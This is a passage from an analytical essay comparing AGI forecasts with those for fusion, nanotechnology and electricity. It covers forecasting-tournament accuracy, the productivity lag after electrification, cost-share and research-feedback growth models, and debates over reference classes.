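| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
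| MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters have no bias, results should beat their median forecast about half the time, and these probabilities should average about 50 per cent over many questions. Both groups' averages were well below that. If the four results were independent, an unbiased forecaster would get an average as low as the experts' about 4 per cent of the time, and one as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1 per cent of the time. But the same improvements in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. That makes bad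 luck a more plausible explanation than those percentages suggest, at least for the experts.

Participants had to make their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They already had evidence that AI could improve faster than forecasters expected. In August 2021, professional forecasters had predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 would be about 13 per cent. Google's Minerva model scored 50 per cent that month, just as the tournament was starting, but the participants still underestimated AI progress.

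Superforecasters also underestimated spending, predicting that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) noted before the deadline that this forecast was already wrong. Some participants with low forecasts had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting back.

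Later forecasts of AI test scores were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the best score was 40.7 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the best score was 72.6 per cent. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters had an easier task, because they were looking only about a year ahead and had already seen the progress that followed ChatGPT. But their accuracy is a reason not to correct every new AI forecast by the size of the 2022 error.

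### Climate technology fell short

Producers make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. It could replace fossil fuels in industries such as steelmaking if it were cheap enough. In 2024 it cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

The other technology was direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air. These machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, about 32 times the actual amount, and experts had expected 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

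A delay at one plant may explain part of this error. In 2022 the American oil company Occidental planned to open a plant in Texas in late 2024 that would remove up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, far more than all existing plants combined, but it did not open on time. Even if it had, it would have removed little in 2024, so the forecasts would still have been much too high.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. General optimism about technology would produce this pattern without any special insight into AI. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not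 statistically significant.

### The technology or the type of question?

The same pool of people, forecasting in the same few months, was too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen. These results count against the idea that forecasters expect every new technology too early. Someone who wants to lower AI forecasts because fusion forecasts were too optimistic has to explain the difference.

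But the AI and climate questions also measured different things. Three of the four AI results were test scores and the fourth was a competition result, while the climate results were a price and a quantity. One laboratory with one good model can set a record test score. For hydrogen to become cheap, many companies have to raise money, obtain permits, build plants and find customers. Perhaps people underestimate what laboratories can do and overestimate how fast industry can build, whatever the technology.

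A separate tournament gives some support to this explanation, because its forecasters made both kinds of error even though it covered only AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) found no overall bias, but the forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, possibly by chance.

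Prieto doubts that all these measures are very informative about AI progress. One tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they did not capture the large rise in AI investment that followed.

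Other evidence is mixed. Forecasts of self-driving cars were far too early even though the cars use AI, which suggests that physical deployment is what forecasters get wrong. On the other hand, superforecasters underestimated the cost of the largest training run, which is a measure of spending rather than a test score. Some physical technologies have also advanced faster than forecast. For years, the International Energy Agency greatly underestimated the growth of solar power.

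In a fairer test, the same people would forecast both test results and deployment for each technology. It could pair AI's test scores with the energy gain of experimental fusion reactors, and the number of jobs AI does with the amount of hydrogen sold. The 2022 results cover only half of this comparison. They are fairly good evidence that informed people underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow, but weak evidence about how soon AI will do most jobs at a competitive price. AGI requires the ability to do those jobs at a comparable cost, but not widespread use, so it falls somewhere between test results and deployment.

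### How well simple trends did

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either method. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change method, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

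The participants had some skill at forecasting. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly level with the worst 3 per cent of participants. The mechanical methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

This is a reason to be wary of arguments that an AI trend is about to end. The participants who expected training costs to stay low had sensible arguments, but they were wrong within two years. However, the test covered less than three years, and trends can end after lasting much longer than that, as fusion's did in 1995. The tournament therefore supports extrapolating AI progress to 2027 or 2028 much more strongly than to 2040.

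### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the distant future. If they had, other people would have had a good reason to adopt it. The experts' better results on AI tests are therefore only a weak reason to prefer their long-term forecasts.

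The two groups disagreed less about when AI would become powerful than about its effects. Rodriguez and Harris report that the median date for "advanced AI", which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3 per cent. AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

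Wording also made a large difference. In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070, although they had given advanced AI an even chance by 2060. The survey's definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. The superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel gave AGI an 80 per cent chance this century, but they were using yet another definition, so a change of mind can explain only part of the difference.

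In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing good arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when the answer is too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them.

In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. The institute then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow this gap. Participants estimated how they would react to the answers, and by those estimates even the best question would close the gap by only about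 one percentage point. The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 per cent.

### The questions due in 2030

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If he has, that result alone will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

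Other questions cover the share of people working or looking for work in rich countries, and the share of the American economy from software and information services. The institute will also recheck the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of direct air capture. Forecasters can then compare AI with climate technology by their effects outside the laboratory, although many things besides AI affect employment and the size of the software industry.

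## Electricity, and whether AI would change more than it did

People who expect AI to change the world often compare it with electricity, and so do people who expect the change to take decades. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that businesses use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. It transformed industry, but American factories had electric motors for about 35 years before their productivity rose much.

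### The delay between the motor and the productive factory

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts that ran through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. Factory owners began using electric motors in 1884, but steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the power for machinery around 1900, according to Devine (1983). By 1929 electric motors provided 78 per cent. The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He put the motors' share at under 5 per cent in 1899 and found that it took about two more decades to reach half.

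*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change into three stages. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts. Then they split the machines into groups and gave each group a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

The first two stages saved little, because electricity was only a slightly cheaper way to turn the machines. The large gains came from removing the shafts. Walls no longer had to support them, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one department for repairs without stopping the whole plant.

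David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe how suddenly the benefits of electricity arrived. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few isolated inventions cannot explain it. Across the private economy, productivity rose by 22 per cent in that decade, or about 2 per cent a year.

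Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, tearing them down would have lost money, and electricity from regional power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity was also not the only cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s. The United States had stopped mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this pushed employers to keep workers longer and use them better, and that the new factories helped employers do both.

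Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966 but only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. David argued that a general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, laws and forms of organisation, which usually take decades. Owning an office computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because employees had to learn to use it. Productivity growth recovered in the late 1990s, though by less than a percentage point a year.

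Some causes of the delay apply much less to AI than to electric motors. A company can rent AI over the internet without rebuilding its premises. It still has to choose which decisions to hand over, who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes, which is more like rearranging a factory than buying a motor. AGI might remove even this obstacle. Unlike an electric motor, a system that can do any cognitive job could help to reorganise the company around itself, or take over a job as a new employee does. The electrical precedent is therefore a better guide to today's AI than to AGI.

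### How experts rate AI's impact by 2040

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what level AI would reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the higher levels.

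| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

The experts consider electricity's level the single most likely result, but they give AI the same 35 per cent chance of exceeding it. Members of the public expect noticeably less. Among panellists who had also answered in mid-2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The levels have no unit of measurement, so these averages show little more than the direction of change.

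The ratings combine likelihood, timing and consequence. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and thinks it will matter more than farming could still put AI at level 8 in 2040. The panel's answers on dates imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but many panellists apparently think AI could rank above electricity before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

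### Cheap electricity and cheap thinking

A simple formula allows a rough comparison between AI and fusion. Hulten's theorem, a result in economics, implies that when part of the economy becomes cheaper to run,

gain in total output ≈ that part's share of the economy × the proportion by which its costs fall

Americans spend roughly $500 billion a year on electricity, a little under 2 per cent of national output. Somewhat more than half of that pays for generation and the rest for delivery, so generation is about 1 per cent of the economy. If fusion halved the cost of generation, output would rise by about 0.5 per cent. If fusion made generation free, output would rise by about 1 per cent, which is how much the American economy normally grows in five months. These estimates leave out cleaner air and a more stable climate, which are a large part of the case for fusion.

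Cognitive labour is a much larger part of the economy than electricity generation. Pay makes up roughly 60 per cent of American national income. If half of that pay is for mainly cognitive work, which is an assumption, such work accounts for about 30 per cent of the economy, some thirty times the share of electricity generation. AGI that cost as much as a human worker would save nothing, but if its cost fell to a tenth of a wage, the formula gives a gain of 27 per cent. The same proportional fall in the cost of generating electricity gives a gain of 0.9 per cent.

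The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem to argue that AI's effects would be modest. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he took about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed to AI and 23 per cent of those as worth automating, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the other two factors in the calculation, labour's share of costs and the saving on each task. Their product must be about 14 per cent to produce the 0.66 per cent figure.

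Acemoglu's number is small because he was estimating what AI of the early 2020s could profitably do within a decade. By definition, AGI could do practically all cognitive tasks, so we can infer little about its effects from his result. The share also depends on the threshold a researcher sets for counting work as exposed to AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

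The formula is accurate for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on how easily people can substitute what has become cheap for everything else. In one case, the economy needs cognitive work and other inputs in fixed proportions, so a building firm with unlimited free architects still needs the same number of bricks. In another, substitution is easy enough that customers keep spending the same share of their income on cognitive work, and so buy ten times as much when its price falls by 90 per cent.

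| What becomes 90% cheaper | Share of economy | Gain by the simple formula | Gain with fixed proportions | Gain with constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Cognitive labour | 30% | 27% | 37% | 100% |

Fusion's effect is small on any of these assumptions, while AI's ranges from large to enormous. With fixed proportions, even free cognitive labour would raise output by only 43 per cent (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), because everything else would then be the constraint. All the calculations assume that the people AI replaces find equally valuable work, and society would gain less if they didn't.

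Power was a small part of a manufacturer's costs, so an economist in 1900 who judged factory electrification by cost shares would have predicted a small gain and missed the new factory layouts. Fusion might surprise people in the same way if it made electricity so cheap that new uses, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, made sense. But it would supply the same electricity we already use, so it would mainly improve an existing general-purpose technology. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) count nanotechnology and biotechnology as general-purpose technologies, but think that neither could affect society as broadly as AI.

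### A technology that could invent the others

Cost shares also leave out AI's effect on research, the main reason people give for thinking AI differs in kind from electricity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while setting aside the most important ways AI might affect it.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also surpass them at designing machines, so it would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. In 2021 Karnofsky argued that AI would not need every human ability to have this effect, as long as it could automate the work that advances science and technology. The same year, Davidson judged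 it plausible that AI could raise world economic growth to 30 per cent a year this century, about ten times its usual rate.

If they are right, AGI's consequences include those of the other moonshots. AI systems could do research on reactor designs, molecular machines and better AI. Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, expects a population of superhuman AI systems to take only a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Fusion and nanotechnology could help AI by providing power or better chips, but neither could do the research.

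Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates this outlook into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at nearly every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and doubt the third. In that case, AGI might be likely and near, but its effects might still spread as slowly as those of electricity did.

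### When automated research would speed up growth

Economists often describe research with an equation for how fast technology improves:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if the easy discoveries are used up first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

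growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1)

While people do the research, L grows no faster than the supply of researchers. If L grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, technology eventually grows at a rate of λn/(1 − φ). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and an equation equivalent to φ = −1.4, with research effort growing by 4 per cent a year. Technology then improves by 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. On these figures, technology can keep improving at that pace only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

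AI could change this by making research labour depend on technology. Suppose that better technology produces AI researchers in proportion, so that L = cA, where c is a constant. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = δ·c^λ·A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as technology improves. If the sum is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. With a sum of 1.5, each doubling of technology takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, technology would become infinite after about 34 years. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to slow growth before then.

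The values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* add up to −0.65, far below 1. If research labour grew only in proportion to technology, each doubling of technology would take about three times as long as the last. The paper's argument therefore relies on the effective number of AI researchers growing at least fivefold a year for a decade once AI contributes as much research effort as people do. On that assumption, technology becomes around 50 times better in ten years, which would take more than 300 years at the ordinary pace.

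In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the power capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, an average of 17 per cent a year. Developers can also devote more of that capacity to AI research and buy chips that do more computation per watt. Even so, much of the fivefold growth would have to come from better software.

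For AI software, λ + φ could be higher than for technology in general, and the link to research labour is more direct. If programmers make an AI system twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the condition for acceleration is that doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. This is equivalent to the earlier condition because, when φ is below 1, λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is.

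A lasting acceleration requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to learn the remaining research tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, more and more AI researchers will wait for a few people to do the tasks AI cannot, and progress will slow. If AI learns every task but does not become cheaper to run, there will be too few AI researchers to keep up as new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a software-only singularity largely because they expect different returns from this loop.

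Nobody yet knows whether the returns are high enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity usually declines as a field matures. For example, the chip industry needed more and more researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. The paper predicts that AI research will get harder too, but suggests this may be only a minor obstacle once AI systems can do the research. That seems too optimistic, because if λ + φ is below 1, automating research would bring a burst of progress that then faded, perhaps quickly.

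### Experiments and materials

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time. Suppose half of a project's duration is thinking and half is waiting for experiments. If AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the project would take half as long. AI could then shorten it further only by reducing the number of experiments or speeding them up.

Fusion has many steps of this kind. An AI system might propose a hundred new alloys for a reactor wall in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to find out how well each one withstands years of neutron bombardment. Good simulations could eliminate most of the candidates, but engineers would need enough measurements to trust the simulations, and then they would have to build the plant.

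Growth economists have put such bottlenecks into their models. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that AI could in principle cause runaway growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve limit it in practice. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reached a similar conclusion for an economy in which tasks cannot easily replace one another. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, however, improvements in one field of research help the others, and runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes Davidson's conditions for runaway growth as demanding.

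These models treat all technology as one quantity, so they cannot predict when AI would deliver a fusion plant or a nanofactory. In July 2026 Epoch AI called this the missing half of the debate. Its researchers think it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. But they say hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the later inventions are, and that without this there is little support for the claim that nanotechnology would arrive in a year or two.

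Epoch AI proposes estimating how long AI workers would need to develop one precisely defined technology, given explicit assumptions about the number, speed and ability of the workers and the machines they control. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build a nanofactory within a few years, more capable ones presumably could too. Snodin's 40 per cent chance that transformative AI would deliver advanced nanotechnology by 2040 is a guess rather than an estimate of this kind.

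The only public example Epoch AI knows of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. He found that the system could double in size within weeks. If the design is sound, energy supply would be a much weaker bottleneck than today's construction times suggest. But the design assumes the economy already has the robots, and how long they would take to build is disputed.

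### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they mean that people and institutions decide how to use a technology and how fast to adopt it, and that AI will remain a tool people can control. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

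Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating three processes, each with its own pace. Researchers develop new AI methods, companies turn the methods into applications, and people adopt the applications and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole sequence to take decades, which they present as the median outcome without giving probabilities. Rapid progress in AI's abilities does not refute their forecast, because they expect most of the delay to come from adoption.

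Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how much AI could change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will determine the pace. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them.

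Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptics about this bottleneck, but also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change their procedures. On this view, a society can choose to shorten the delay, so AI need not take the forty-odd years that electrification did.

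A society may also want the delay. Regulators require clinical trials to protect patients, and a faster AI doesn't make an untested drug safer. The strongest reply to the normal-technology view is that competition could force quick adoption. A firm or an army that let AI make its decisions might outperform rivals that kept people in charge, and those rivals would then have to do the same or lose. Competition has forced quick adoption before, though usually one industry at a time and rarely in hospitals or courts.

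Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such disputes are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less about AI systems themselves. The way both sides use the example of electricity fits this view. But some of the disputed points can be measured, including AI's effect on the speed of research and on economic growth.

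### The evidence on growth and research

AI has not yet raised economic growth by much. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives American baselines for 2025 of 2.4 per cent growth in output and 1 per cent growth in total factor productivity, both ordinary rates. But productivity figures from 1905 would not have shown how important electricity was either. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation that the statistics do not count as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Both sides would therefore have predicted ordinary growth in 2025, and it does little to decide between them.

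The evidence on research is stronger but uneven. AI has proved famous theorems, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AI scores on a set of 15 very hard programming problems, which the institute chose as a sign of AI's ability to help with AI research. The median expert expected a score of 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though this meant solving only five problems.

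AI has done less well at open-ended research. When Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents do AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer agents. The growth model assumes that AI can choose good questions as well as answer them, so passing this test would be more informative than proving another theorem.

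For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, runs a business as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work. They gave a 47 per cent chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI would still be much more capable than it was at the time of the survey.

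Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent when no scenario was specified. Total factor productivity would grow by 2 per cent a year in 2030 and 2.5 per cent in 2050, about as fast as in the 1920s. To explain why growth would not be faster, the economists cited the long delays after electrification, the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, the ageing population and the fact that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent.

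The extra percentage point would make the economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger. The cost-share formula gives a similar figure, 27 per cent, if cognitive labour becomes 90 per cent cheaper, before counting any effect on research. The median forecast therefore implies little growth from scientific breakthroughs, especially as the scenario also includes robots that do physical work. Yet the economists thought faster research was the most likely way for AI to raise growth, and the respondents with the highest forecasts emphasised such breakthroughs.

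Output may be a poor measure of such a world. Epoch AI notes that measured output could even grow more slowly under full automation. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent might also produce a cure for cancer or a new kind of weapon. The survey's respondents disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. An economist and an AI researcher who agreed on the date of AGI could still expect growth rates that differed tenfold.

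## Whether AGI and the other technologies form one class

People who expect AI to spread slowly compare it with electricity, and people who expect AGI to arrive late compare it with fusion. Each comparison helps only if the two technologies are alike in whatever determines how fast they spread or when they arrive. The table compares AGI with seven other technologies on five features that people in this debate think affect how soon a technology arrives.

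| Technology | Known mechanism? | One attempt | Growth of inputs | Value of partial success | Existing competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | No theory of what it requires | Hours for a small test, months for a new model | Very fast | High, as customers already pay | Human workers |
| Fusion power | Physics yes, durable materials no | Years or decades, and up to many billions of dollars | Slow for decades, faster recently | Almost none until a plant sells electricity | Every other power station |
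| Molecular nanotechnology | Only on paper | No complete system to test | Slow | Low | Ordinary manufacturing |
| Atomic bomb | Yes, by 1942 | Under three years, with several methods at once | Extremely fast | Low | None |
| Moon landing | Yes | Months between test flights | Fast until the mid-1960s | Mostly prestige | None |
| Human genome | Yes | Days for a batch of fragments | Fast, as sequencing became cheaper | High for researchers | None |
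| Self-driving cars | Partly | Weeks or months for new software | Fast | Low for a taxi that still needs a driver | Human drivers |
| Computer chips | Yes | About two years for a new generation | Fast | High, as every generation sells | Older chips |

AGI has something in common with each of the other technologies but matches none of them. Like fusion, it has a long record of missed dates and must compete on price with something that already works. Like molecular nanotechnology, it has no agreed measure of how much work remains. Rivals are spending on it with an urgency similar to that of the race for the atomic bomb, although the bomb's builders knew which reaction they needed. Chips and the Human Genome Project are the most similar to AGI in how quickly each attempt can be made and how inputs grow, but the genome project had a definite goal of sequencing three billion letters. Self-driving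 cars use methods similar to those of today's AI systems and had similar trouble with reliability.

The choice of features can decide the answer. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a forum post, ranked the two technologies by known physics, agreed blueprints and funding, and fusion was then ahead on all three. A ranking based only on how long an attempt takes and how valuable partial success is would have put AGI first. Eight cases are also too few to show which of five features matter, especially when the person choosing the features already knows how most of the cases turned out.

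### The case for grouping them

The argument for putting AGI in the same class as fusion and nanotechnology is mostly that people who work on ambitious technologies tend to make the same forecasting mistakes, whatever the technology.

One mistake is to trust a detailed plan. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the extra detail only made people more optimistic. A month-by-month scenario of AI progress contains far more detail than a shopping plan and may be prone to the same error.

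*The Outside View isn't magic* distinguishes two sources of such errors, an incomplete model and a bias towards optimism. People who face the same situation regularly tend to correct their models, but the bias usually remains. AGI forecasters have had no chance to correct either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate current ones.

Enthusiasts also tend to believe that their own technology is the exception. Yudkowsky quotes Hanson recalling that people in the 1990s said the old rules did not apply to internet companies. A letter about fusion in Physics Today suggests that predictions about a technology still in its exploratory stage can rest more on enthusiasm than on hard facts.

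In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), a blogger called taw classed the Singularity, the transformation that some people expect from superhuman AI, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw gave that class a success rate of zero, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI was highly probable, but doubted that they would.

### The case against grouping them

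Readers objected that taw's class leaves out successes. Before December 1903, every attempt at powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine had also failed. Nuclear weapons and the Moon landing had no precedent either. The blogger replied that highly unusual things do happen but are extremely hard to predict reliably, and another reader added that cranks greatly outnumber people like the Wright brothers.

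A careful person in 1900 had good reason to think a flying machine was more feasible than a perpetual motion machine, because birds fly, whereas perpetual motion would break known physical laws. The human brain is similar evidence that AGI is possible. This makes AGI much more likely to come true than a typical prophecy, though it doesn't tell us when.

Promises of abundance also have a better record than one might expect. People in rich countries have enormous amounts of food, clothing, light and recorded music by the standards of 1800. It is less clear how many people predicted this decades ahead, so these cases are better evidence that abundance can arrive than that predictions of it are reliable.

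Reference classes work, as one reader explained, because things with the same visible features usually share the hidden features that determine what happens. Kahneman's curriculum teams shared a visible task, and with it the hidden difficulties of committees, revisions and lost enthusiasm. AGI, fusion and nanotechnology most visibly share grand promises. Such promises probably go together with optimistic promoters and a need for funding, but they have no obvious connection with how long an experiment takes or how fast its inputs get cheaper.

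The moonshot class is therefore a good reason to discount dates given by people who are raising money or promoting a vision, but a much weaker reason to discount a forecast based on measurements of AI systems.

### Classes based on what drives progress

Some researchers have tried to group technologies by the hidden features directly. McNerney (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, models a technology as a set of components that affect one another. Engineers try a random change to a component, which forces changes to the components connected with it, and they keep the result only if the total cost falls. After many attempts, the cost follows a power law:

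cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1, ten times as many attempts cut the cost by 90 per cent when the components are independent (d = 1), but by only 21 per cent when each change affects ten components. A complicated, tightly connected machine improves slowly because a change that helps one part usually harms another.

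Fusion plants are machines of this kind. Tang and colleagues (2026, *Nature Energy*) used the plants' size, complexity and need for customisation to estimate how fast their cost would fall. They expect a fall of 2 to 8 per cent each time the total amount built doubles, whereas existing projections assume 8 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent per doubling, costs would halve once the total built had grown about ninefold, but at 5 per cent it would have to grow nearly 12,000-fold.

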